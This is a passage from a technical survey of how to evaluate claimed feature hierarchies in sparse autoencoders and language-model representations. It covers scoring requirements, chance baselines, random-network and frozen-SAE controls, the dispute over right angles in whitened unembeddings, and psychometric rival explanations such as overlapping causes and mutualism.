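The paper's main experiment used layer 5 of GPT-2 small and SAEs with 24,576 latents, with 32 to 80 active at a time. For each SAE, the team sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of the latents and trained a probe for every proposed child. A link passed if the parent and child directions were both among the five most similar to the probe. A random latent has about a 0.02% chance of being in the top five, so a link is unlikely to pass by chance.

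Tree SAEs had a substantially higher pass rate than ordinary, Matryoshka and MP-SAEs, whether the links came from the built-in tree or from masked cosine similarity. The pass rate was slightly higher with the built-in tree.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Coverage and direction leave out much of what people expect from a hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues therefore set out seven requirements and a score for each. The score for interpretability is the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly they activate the latent:

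s = Σ aᵢaⱼ sim(i, j) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the latent's strength on image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sim(i, j) is the cosine similarity of two images' embeddings. A latent for one breed of dog should have a higher s than a latent for animals, so s also serves as a measure of how specific a latent is. The other scores build on this or on the activations:

| Requirement | Score | Chance level |
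|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | s | Average similarity of two random images |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of links where s is higher for the child than for the parent | 0.5 |
| Sibling similarity | Average similarity between the children's typical images | Average for all latents in the SAE |
| Activation implication | P(parent active, given child active) | Parent's firing rate |
| Activation dominance | P(parent at least as strong as child, given both active) | 0.5 |
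| Frequent refinement | P(at least one child active, given parent active) | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)… |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation of the parent's strength with its strongest child's, on inputs where any child is active | 0 |

The chance levels for implication and in the last two rows assume that the latents are independent. The children's firing rates are r₁, r₂, and so on. Some chance levels are far from zero. With 16 children that each fire on 1% of inputs, a parent will have an active child 15% of the time by chance, and with 100 children the figure is 63%. The chance level for sibling similarity was 0.61 for an ordinary SAE on CLIP, 0.85 for the H-SAE on CLIP, and only 0.03 for an ordinary SAE on DINOv2. Siblings with a similarity of 0.8 would therefore be unusually alike in the DINOv2 SAE but less alike than average in the H-SAE.

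The team trained six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. For CLIP and DINOv2 they used one embedding per image, and for Gemma 4 the activations at 280 positions in each image. They used separate images to train the SAEs, build the graphs and calculate the scores. The CLIP graphs had the following sizes, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Latents in graph | Links | Parents | Latents below the second level |
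|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TopK) | 2,120 | 3,011 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 361 | 0 |

The EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to fixed groups of latents, did no better than the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, but its parents were often weaker than their children and seldom had an active child. Nested sparsity improved the co-activation scores. Nested dictionaries reduced absorption, but their abstractness was roughly at chance level. The methods ranked similarly on all three encoders, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty lies in SAE training, not in the embeddings.

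Some of the depth of the nested-sparsity graph may come from near-duplicate latents. For about 1,700 latents, more than half of the images that activated either the latent or its closest sibling activated both. This happened mainly at the lower levels, where specificity also increased little. Near-duplicates also raise sibling similarity.

The H-SAE's abstractness score was near zero, well below the chance level of 0.5, because the incoherent children had an s close to that of random images and almost always lower than the parent's. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the tree would make sense if it were turned upside down.

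The score can also be high when the parent is meaningless. A parent that is equally active on every image has the same s as random images, so any coherent child counts as more specific and its link passes. The dense latent from GPT-2 small would probably score very well on such a test. Abstractness is therefore informative only if the parent is interpretable. The score does work on a sensible hierarchy, reaching 0.94 on the human-built ImageNet class tree.

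No single score is safe to use alone. When the team used masked cosine similarity instead of coverage, they got a graph for the MP-SAE too. The parent was at least as strong as the child, as it should be, in 94% of cases where both were active. But the graph's coverage was only 0.12 and its abstractness only 0.03. The 94% dominance score may be high because an MP-SAE picks the strongest match first.

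### Soft absorption

In soft absorption, the parent stays active but becomes weaker as the child becomes stronger. Suppose that on three images the child has strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the parent has strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Coverage is 1, but the rank correlation is −1 and the parent is stronger than the child on only two of the three images.

Grandien and colleagues found that the average conditional correlation was positive for every SAE type, but that each type also had many families with a negative correlation. This was true even of the H-SAE, which guarantees coverage, and of both Matryoshka designs. Strengthening or weakening a parent to steer a model would therefore have inconsistent effects on images that differ only in how clearly they show the child.

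A negative correlation can also have causes other than absorption. The team centred and normalised the embeddings before training. If this gives all embeddings about the same length, then when one latent contributes more, the others tend to contribute less. With two directions at right angles and a total length of 1, a child at 0.6 implies a parent at 0.8, and a child at 0.8 implies a parent at 0.6, even without absorption. In a real SAE, many active latents share the length, so the effect on one pair should be smaller, but the right baseline is still the correlation between unrelated latents that are often active together, not zero.

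### Scores that are high by design

The built-in links in a Tree SAE or H-SAE have perfect coverage because of the architecture, so their coverage is no evidence about the network. The problem is milder for most of Grandien and colleagues' graphs, because their SAEs don't guarantee coverage. But the team selected links by coverage, so although high coverage on new images confirms that the selection didn't just reflect chance patterns in the first sample, it isn't separate evidence for the links.

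Training can also favour a score without guaranteeing it. The Tree SAE has to reconstruct the input at each level, so with two levels its loss is

‖x − parents' part‖² + ‖x − parents' part − children's part‖²

This puts pressure on parents to represent their children's concepts, which is half of what the reconstruction condition measures. *Tree SAE* makes the connection explicit. For a single concept and nearly perpendicular directions, the paper shows that the loss comes to about

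2 − 2Sₚ² − S꜀²

where Sₚ and S꜀ are the similarities of the parent and child directions to the concept. The ordinary loss is about 1 − Sₚ² − S꜀², which is already at its lowest when the child represents the concept alone and the parent is unrelated. The Tree SAE's loss excludes that outcome, and the paper presents this as an advantage of the design. As evidence about GPT-2 small, it makes the Tree SAE's lead less convincing.

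The circularity is only partial. When parent and child are at right angles, Sₚ² + S꜀² is at most 1, so the formula is lowest when Sₚ = 1 and S꜀ = 0. In that case the parent captures the whole concept and the reconstruction score is zero, which the paper recognises as a possible outcome. A parent with several different children can't match all of them, so a real SAE has to compromise, and the paper reports that some links in the tree still fail the condition. Matryoshka SAEs also have a level-by-level loss but scored lower, so the loss alone doesn't explain the result.

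The way the Tree SAE assigns children is another reason for caution. From time to time during training, the algorithm moves inactive children to parents with a large accumulated error, regardless of meaning. A link can therefore begin as a way to put an unused latent to use, and the child then learns whatever is useful on that parent's inputs. The experiment shows that this often produces related pairs, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-2 small itself uses the parent when it represents the child.

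*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) raises the same issue. It learns several SAEs together with the links between them and imposes structural constraints during training, so high co-activation between its parents and children is partly a training target. Scores that the training doesn't favour would be more informative. For the Tree SAE, conditional correlation would be a good choice, but the comparison by Grandien and colleagues didn't include it.

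### What to report for each link

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by deciding on the analysis before seeing the final scores:

1. Use separate documents or images to train the SAE, find links and measure them. Splitting by token isn't enough, because tokens from one document share a topic.
2. Before opening the measurement set, fix the minimum number of inputs per latent, the strength that counts as active and the threshold for each statistic.
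3. To choose the coverage threshold, pair each latent's activations with another latent's activations from different documents. This keeps the firing rates but breaks any real association, so the links that remain are accidental. An SAE with 6,144 latents has about 38 million ordered pairs, and a threshold that only one unrelated pair in a million passes will still produce about 38 false links.
4. For each link, report coverage beside the parent's firing rate, and the parent's typical strength on the child's inputs beside its strength elsewhere. Add the direction score beside that of random latents, and the correlation in strength beside that of unrelated pairs that are often active together.
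5. For each family, report sibling similarity, the overlap between siblings and the frequency of refinement, each with its chance level.
6. Mark every statistic that the architecture guarantees, the loss favours or the link selection used.
7. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole documents, the unit that Suvorikova and colleagues use. If all 400 tokens that activate a child come from five documents, the coverage estimate depends on five cases, not 400.
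8. Repeat the analysis with looser and stricter thresholds, and report how many links survive.

Suvorikova and colleagues also require researchers to choose their comparisons in advance or using independent data. Someone who picks the ten best-looking links and then calculates ordinary confidence intervals from the same documents will be too confident in all ten.

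## Comparing the result with cases where there is no learned hierarchy

Even if a link exceeds its chance level, the analysis might find similar links almost anywhere. Researchers can check this by repeating the whole analysis on a null baseline, a system or data set that lacks the claimed structure. If the baseline gives much the same result, the result is not evidence that the network learned a hierarchy. But baselines differ in what they remove, and one dispute about right angles between word vectors depended on that difference.

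### The right-angle prediction

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token. At this point the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y), called an unembedding, for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to

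exp(λ · γ(y))

The team wanted a vector for each concept that raises the probability of that concept when added to λ, and changes nothing else. Adding the "animal" vector should make "dog" and "eagle" more likely, but it shouldn't make mammals more likely relative to birds. They proved that if such a vector exists, all animal words have the same component along it, and all other words have none. A mammal is then exactly as much an animal as any other animal, so moving from "animal" to "mammal" leaves the component along "animal" unchanged:

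animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The theory predicts that a parent is at right angles to its child's refinement and to the difference between two of its children. It also predicts that successive refinements are at right angles to each other.

These predictions need a choice of coordinates. One can stretch the token vectors along some axis and shrink λ to match, and every probability stays the same although the angles change. The team fixed the coordinates by whitening the token vectors:

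g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − average γ)

The formula moves the average token to zero, then rescales the space so that the tokens are spread equally in every direction. In earlier work, the team had argued that this puts two concepts at right angles if either can change without the other, as with a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to.

In the first version of the experiment, Park and colleagues used the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts in WordNet that had at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. Each concept's words included those of all its descendants. They estimated each concept's vector by looking for a direction along which its words had nearly the same value, far from zero. For most concepts, the fifth of the words they had set aside also had about the predicted value. Successive refinements were nearly at right angles to each other, as the theory required. The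 final version added Meta's LLaMA-3.

### Bleggs, rubes and an untrained vocabulary

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on cases where they thought the geometry should fail. They tried categories of emotions, in which joy and sadness are opposites, and five nonsense categories, each a list of roughly a hundred random objects. They also replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random vectors. Their plots looked much the same in each case, and they concluded that the right angles came from whitening and the large number of dimensions.

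Their proof uses a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. With at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors equally long and perpendicular, whatever they were before. Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", that d, e and f are "rubes", and that a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". If the token vectors have length 1 and "blegg" is the average of its three tokens, then

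blegg · lant = 1/3

blegg · blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0

The prediction holds exactly for a made-up hierarchy. The published proof adds the three token vectors, which would give 1 − 3 = −2, but Park and colleagues' rule for the length of a concept vector requires averaging them. Subtracting the average token widens the angles between the six vectors to about 102 degrees, but the result still holds because it only requires all the tokens to be equally similar to one another.

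Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its token vectors perpendicular. But random directions in a space that large are already nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022, so 95% of random pairs fall within 0.043 of zero. Golechha and colleagues argue that a cosine has to be clearly smaller than those of random pairs to be evidence about the model.

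In high dimensions, a vector is nearly perpendicular to the difference between two vectors unrelated to it, so finding "animal" at right angles to "bird − mammal" is unsurprising. The same reasoning doesn't explain a right angle between a parent p and c − p, where c is its child. If p and c are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, then p · (c − p) = −p · p, and the cosine between p and c − p is about −0.71.

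The blegg example avoids this because the lant's only token is also one of the blegg's tokens. The same happens with larger categories. Suppose that all word vectors are perpendicular with length 1, and that a parent has 200 words, 50 of which belong to its child. If p is the average of the parent's word vectors and c is the average of the child's, then p · p and p · c both equal 1/200, so the refinement is exactly perpendicular to the parent. If we instead estimate the parent from 200 words and the child from 50 different ones, p · c is 0 and the cosine between parent and refinement is −0.45. So for random vectors, the right angle arises because the child's words are also included in the parent's average.

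### What the added baselines settle

In a reply to the critique, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described those the team had since added. When they gave each child a random parent, the cosines were no longer near zero, as the arithmetic above predicts. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words but kept every child's words inside its parent's, the cosines were near zero again. After this shuffle, a child might consist of the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent might contain those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Golechha and colleagues were therefore right that overlapping word lists alone produce the pattern.

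The decisive comparison estimated parent and child from different words, and the real vectors kept their right angles while the shuffled ones lost them. So overlap and high dimensionality can't fully explain Gemma's vectors. Animal words also resemble each other enough that one group of them predicts where another group lies. Random unembeddings lack this resemblance, so they should fail this test too, although they passed the original one.

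Park also recalculated the case of joy and sadness, because the critics' plot had compared sadness with emotions in general and had never estimated a vector for joy. The cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the chance spread. Golechha and colleagues had expected a negative value, but a positive one isn't very strange, since people write about joy and sadness in similar contexts. The cosine between sadness and "sadness − joy" was 0.68, which is far from the 0 of a right angle and close to the 0.71 that two unrelated vectors of equal length would give, so opposites do not pass as parent and child.

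Shuffling destroys every resemblance between words, so real vectors can beat the shuffled baseline merely because animal words form a cluster. If we pick 50 animal words at random, they share whatever animal words in general share. Their average therefore has about the same component along "animal" as the whole group's average, and the refinement comes out nearly at right angles to "animal" even when no word is in both samples. The split test thus supports "animal" as a real category but doesn't show that "mammal" is a real subdivision of it. A better baseline for the child would keep the parent and draw random children of the same size. We would then test whether the child's vector separates its held-out words from other animal words, which is much harder than separating them from random words.

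Shuffling also removes any trace of how words occur together in text, so outperforming shuffled vectors doesn't rule out Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence explanation.

Even if the claim about Gemma is right, it covers a small part of the model. Park and colleagues point out that their whitening technique works only for the final layer, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on earlier ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method handles only single-token concepts, which excludes a pair such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player".

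### SAEs on untrained networks

For SAEs, the most obvious baseline is a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several damaged versions of the same models:

- In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix.
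- In another, they did the same but kept the trained vectors for the input and output tokens.
- A third was the model as it stood before its first training step.
- As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

To score interpretability, a language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its interpretability scores.

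A random network can do this well because it still receives real text. Each word enters the network as the same vector every time, and random layers may preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to recover the word. Heap and colleagues suggest that either text is already a sparse mixture of many things before a network processes it, or random layers make their input sparser, but they don't settle which. Sensible labels on a tree's nodes are therefore weak evidence that training produced the tree.

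One measure did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is low when the latent responds to one token and high when it responds to many. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised ones it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth, which suggests that their latents mostly detected single tokens.

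Entropy is useful for evaluating hierarchies because a parent should respond to many different words. A latent for "labrador" could come from an untrained network, but a latent that covers labradors, poodles and terriers is harder to get from one. High entropy isn't enough, because it was also consistently high in the noise control, where the descriptions were nearly useless. A convincing parent needs both high entropy and a useful description. Heap and colleagues did not build hierarchies, so their results don't show how deep a tree an untrained Pythia would yield.

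One version of this control keeps the trained token vectors and randomizes only the later layers. The trained vectors can already place "dog" near "cat", and some of that order may survive the random layers. If a tree appears in this version but disappears when the token vectors are also randomized, it comes from what the model learned about individual words rather than from what the later layers learned.

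### SAEs with random parts

One can also keep the network and randomise the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four SAE types on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time. They gave each SAE as many latents as there were features.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43% of the features. The other three, including the Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7–9%, and almost all of those were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, but still explained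 about 67% of the variance.

Specific concepts in a hierarchy are by definition rarer than general ones. If real SAEs have the same bias towards frequent features, they will find "animal" and miss many breeds of dog, and a drawing of the hierarchy will not show that the breeds are missing. However, the test is severe because it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, while the SAEs that the team trained on Gemma 2 2B mostly had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. Matryoshka SAEs did much better on *SynthSAEBench*, which also has fewer active features per dimension.

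For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with part of each SAE held at random values. Freezing the decoder means that the SAE has to rebuild activations from random directions and can only learn when to use each one. Freezing the encoder fixes what each latent responds to, apart from a threshold, and leaves the directions free. In a "soft-frozen" decoder the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

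| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best latent detects a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs.

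The paper's summary somewhat overstates the baselines' performance by describing them as matching trained SAEs. It uses the best baseline for each measure, so the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. Across two models, three layers and several baselines, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

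The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that point. In 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is nearly 30 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature at 0.8 or better, but a match of 0.6 may be enough to make a latent useful. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, which strengthens their case, but a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner baseline. The trained SAE clearly beats it on reconstruction and editing but barely on probing.

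The right baseline for a hierarchy depends on the kind of tree. A frozen decoder suits a similarity tree, because a tree drawn from it doesn't depend on the network. A frozen encoder is better for an implication tree, because an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when each latent is active. If a frozen encoder produced an equally good implication tree, training the encoder would have added little. The network could still have a hierarchy, since the activations come from a trained network and even random detectors may pick up some of its structure. Testing what the network learned requires a baseline with a random network, because a random SAE only tests the SAE.

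### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, since probes, SAEs and even causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which needs a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with explicit alternatives.

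The paper separates four ways in which such an estimate can fail. Each has a counterpart in feature hierarchies:

| Failure | Meaning | Example in a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the seed, sample or settings, or nobody corrected for multiple comparisons | A link appears in one training run and not the next |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A tree of the months, which lie on a circle |
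| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The pure and the mixed "labrador" direction |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | High coverage offered as proof that the network uses the parent |

Null baselines address much of the mismatch but not non-identifiability. If two trees fit a trained network equally well, both fits may be better than those for every random network by the same margin.

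The test itself is simple. The analyst chooses a statistic T, runs the entire method on B random versions of the network, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions with T at least as large as the observed T) / (B + 1)

For a hierarchy, T could be the number of links that pass a fixed threshold. If none of 20 random networks yields at least as many links as the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them does, p is about 0.095. The formula is valid for any B, but "the entire method" includes training a new SAE and selecting links again for each random network. Reusing the original SAE would give the random networks a dictionary that fits them poorly, which would bias the comparison in favor of the real network.

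*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older Google language model, detected the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token vectors and survives random layers, so it can't count as something those layers computed.

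The third experiment used Pythia-160M and the names of places. A probe on the token vectors alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, which means it explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. After the last random layer, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers improved slightly on the token vectors, and after the last layer their advantage over the random layers was about 25 standard deviations. That difference is statistically overwhelming, but the token vectors already contained most of the geographic information that the probe found in the trained layers. A report on a hierarchy should therefore give the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

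### Parallel analysis

Psychologists have had a test of this kind since 1965, when John Horn proposed parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. A popular rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variance than a single test contributes. If the tests are unrelated and the sample is infinitely large, all the eigenvalues are exactly 1. In a finite sample, some exceed 1 by chance. With nine unrelated tests and 100 people, the largest is typically about 1.5, so the rule would lead a researcher to report a factor that doesn't exist.

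Horn's remedy is to generate many random data sets with the same number of people and tests as the real data, and average their eigenvalues at each rank, from largest to smallest. Starting with the first factor, the analyst keeps each one whose eigenvalue exceeds the random average at the same rank, and stops at the first that doesn't.

This works well for the first factor but is biased against later ones. In the earlier example with verbal, spatial and memory tests, the first three eigenvalues are 3.15, 1.55 and 1.24. The eigenvalues of nine tests always add up to nine, so with 3.15 going to the general factor, the other eight average only 0.73. In the random data, the eight after the first average about 0.94. The threshold for a real group factor is therefore too high, and in a small sample parallel analysis may well detect a general factor but miss one of the groups beneath it. A test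 for a second factor should compare the data with random data that already contain the first.

The same reasoning applies to SAEs. The useful count is of links or levels, not latents, because the researcher fixes the size of the dictionary in advance and an SAE will fill much of it even on random activations. A random network also has no learned features, so a trained network may beat it merely by having features for many separate concepts, with no hierarchy among them. A better baseline has features but no links between them. The planted data of Korznikov and colleagues come close to this, because their 3,200 features are independent and differ widely in frequency. Any tree a method builds from such data is false, and its size indicates how many false links to expect from unrelated features alone.

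### Choosing a baseline

No single baseline rules out every alternative, so the choice should follow from the explanation that a sceptic would offer:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Network with all weights random | Architecture, inputs and extraction method | A hierarchy that comes from the inputs and needs no learning |
| Random layers with trained token vectors | Also what the model learned about single words | A hierarchy already present in the token vectors |
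| Shuffled labels or word lists | Number and size of categories, and their overlaps | A match with WordNet that any categories of that shape would give |
| Random activations with the same mean and covariance | Correlations between the numbers in the activation | A hierarchy that the method builds from correlations alone |
| Independent planted features | Sparsity and firing rates | Links that the method invents between unrelated features |
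| SAE with a frozen encoder or decoder | The trained network and the other half of the SAE | Scores that an SAE gets without learning its features |
| Links shuffled between parents of similar firing rate | Firing rates and number of children | Links that only reflect how often the parent is active |

A test with shuffled labels needs separate words for the parent and child, a precaution that Park's team learned to take. If the child's words are also among the parent's, shuffling keeps the overlap and may reproduce the result.

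The matched-covariance baseline is a new SAE trained on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These vectors have correlations but no sparse features, and as with Thurstone's rotations, no set of directions is more correct than another. If the new SAE still produces a tree, the tree probably follows the few directions along which the activations vary most. This baseline can be too easy to beat, because SAEs tend to reconstruct Gaussian noise poorly. The researcher should check whether the tree from the real activations still does better when both SAEs have a similar reconstruction error.

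Researchers can shuffle the links without training a new SAE. They replace each parent with another latent that is active about equally often, then compare the direction scores, sibling similarity and labels of the real and shuffled families. Coverage is less useful for this comparison if they used it to select the real links.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random, which takes little compute. This works for testing claims about individual neurons, but it can't test an SAE hierarchy. If the dictionary is rotated with the activations, the fit, the latents' activity and the angles between latents don't change, so the tree stays the same.

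Computing time limits how many baselines a team can run. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, training an SAE on each of 20 random networks would take about ten days on one processor, for a single layer and setting. Shuffling the links takes almost no computing time, and a hierarchy that fails to beat the shuffled links doesn't need the slower tests.

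## Comparing the hierarchy with rival explanations of the same data

A hierarchy can beat every random baseline and still be the wrong explanation, because features can be related without sharing a parent. Psychologists have developed two alternative explanations to the general factor, and both have counterparts for features.

### Overlapping causes

Thomson's overlapping sets of dice met Spearman's criterion for a general factor even though they had none. Their implied correlations differ by only 0.016 on average from those of a similar set with a true general factor, and Thomson estimated that telling the two apart would take data from more than 1,000 people.

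Thomson had arranged these overlaps by hand, but the textbook chapter *A Sampling Theory of Ability* (2016), another online reissue, gets the same pattern from overlaps left to chance. Suppose the mind contains N small, independent causes of equal size, and each test draws at random on a share p of them. Two tests then have p₁p₂N causes in common on average. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared causes divided by the geometric mean of the two totals:

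r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If four tests have shares of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, there are three ways to pair them off:

| Pairs | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.56 and 0.30 | 0.168 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.48 and 0.35 | 0.168 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.40 and 0.42 | 0.168 |

The difference between two of these products is called a tetrad, and Spearman treated tetrads of zero as the sign of a general factor. A single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 gives exactly the same six correlations, because each loading is the square root of a share. *Measuring mental capacity* therefore calls the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

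*A gaggle of g's* replies that a pool of causes on which every test can draw is general ability divided into parts, and that a test's share p is the same thing as its general loading. This objection is fair against the random version, which does need a common pool, but weaker against the 1916 dice example, where no cause affected more than half of the tests.

Other evidence can distinguish the two models even if the correlations can't. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) repeat three objections that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised against overlapping causes. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although they should draw on few causes. Repeating digits forwards and backwards seem to need much the same processes, yet the two tests correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes impairs one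 specific ability, whereas damage to shared causes should affect many.

### Abilities that strengthen one another

The same paper proposes another rival, mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow. It compares the mind to a lake. Clean water, plentiful plants and a variety of fish may go together across lakes because each supports the others, without any general "lake factor". In the model, the level xᵢ of each ability changes at the rate

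dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ is the ability's speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose there are four abilities whose limits vary equally and independently from person to person, and every M is 0.1. Solving the four equations gives a correlation of 0.27 between every pair of abilities. A factor analysis would fit these correlations perfectly with one general factor, with loadings of 0.52. If the help is stronger within some groups of abilities than between them, group factors appear as well.

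Mutualism predicts that the general factor grows stronger during childhood, because it holds that abilities start out uncorrelated. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this by calculating omega-hierarchical, a measure of the general factor's strength, for 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The measure rose only weakly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests given at different ages. The paper concludes that the data did not confirm mutualism, but notes important limitations of the test.

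### Broad latents without a parent concept

Among features, the counterpart of Thomson's dice is a set of concepts that overlap in pairs. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of equal length for formal language (u), sums of money (v) and tables (w), and represents three kinds of document as

contract = u + v

price list = v + w

laboratory report = w + u

Each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the average of all three has a similarity of 0.82 to each. A latent in the direction of that average would therefore respond to all three, and someone would probably label it "paperwork", even though the three have no property in common.

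Now suppose the network does have a "paperwork" direction p, and for each kind of document it adds a refinement as long as p and perpendicular to both p and the other refinements. Again, every pair has a similarity of 0.5, and the average has a similarity of 0.82 to each vector. The two sets of vectors are the same apart from a rotation, so measuring the lengths of the three vectors and the angles between them can't show whether there is a parent.

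A fourth kind of document can distinguish the two accounts. If the first is right, a statute might be u plus something peculiar to statutes, so its similarity would be 0.5 to contracts and laboratory reports but 0 to price lists. If "paperwork" is a real parent and statutes are among its children, the similarity should be 0.5 to all three. A proposed parent should therefore predict how similar new children are to the old ones.

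The nearest counterpart of mutualism is a family of latents linked directly to each other. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe the on-off patterns of latents with the Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. Each latent has a value s of +1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the probability of a pattern is proportional to

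exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The h terms account for how often each latent is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after controlling for all the others.

This model contains no parent, but it can imitate one exactly. If all the couplings equal the same positive number c, the pair term is, up to a constant factor, exp(cS²/2), where S is the sum of all the s values. A standard identity gives

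exp(cS²/2) = average of exp(√c θS) over a normally distributed θ

The right-hand side describes latents that are not linked to each other but all depend on one hidden variable, θ. Uniformly positive couplings therefore cannot be used to distinguish a common parent from mutual support among the latents.

### Why the better fit can be the wrong model

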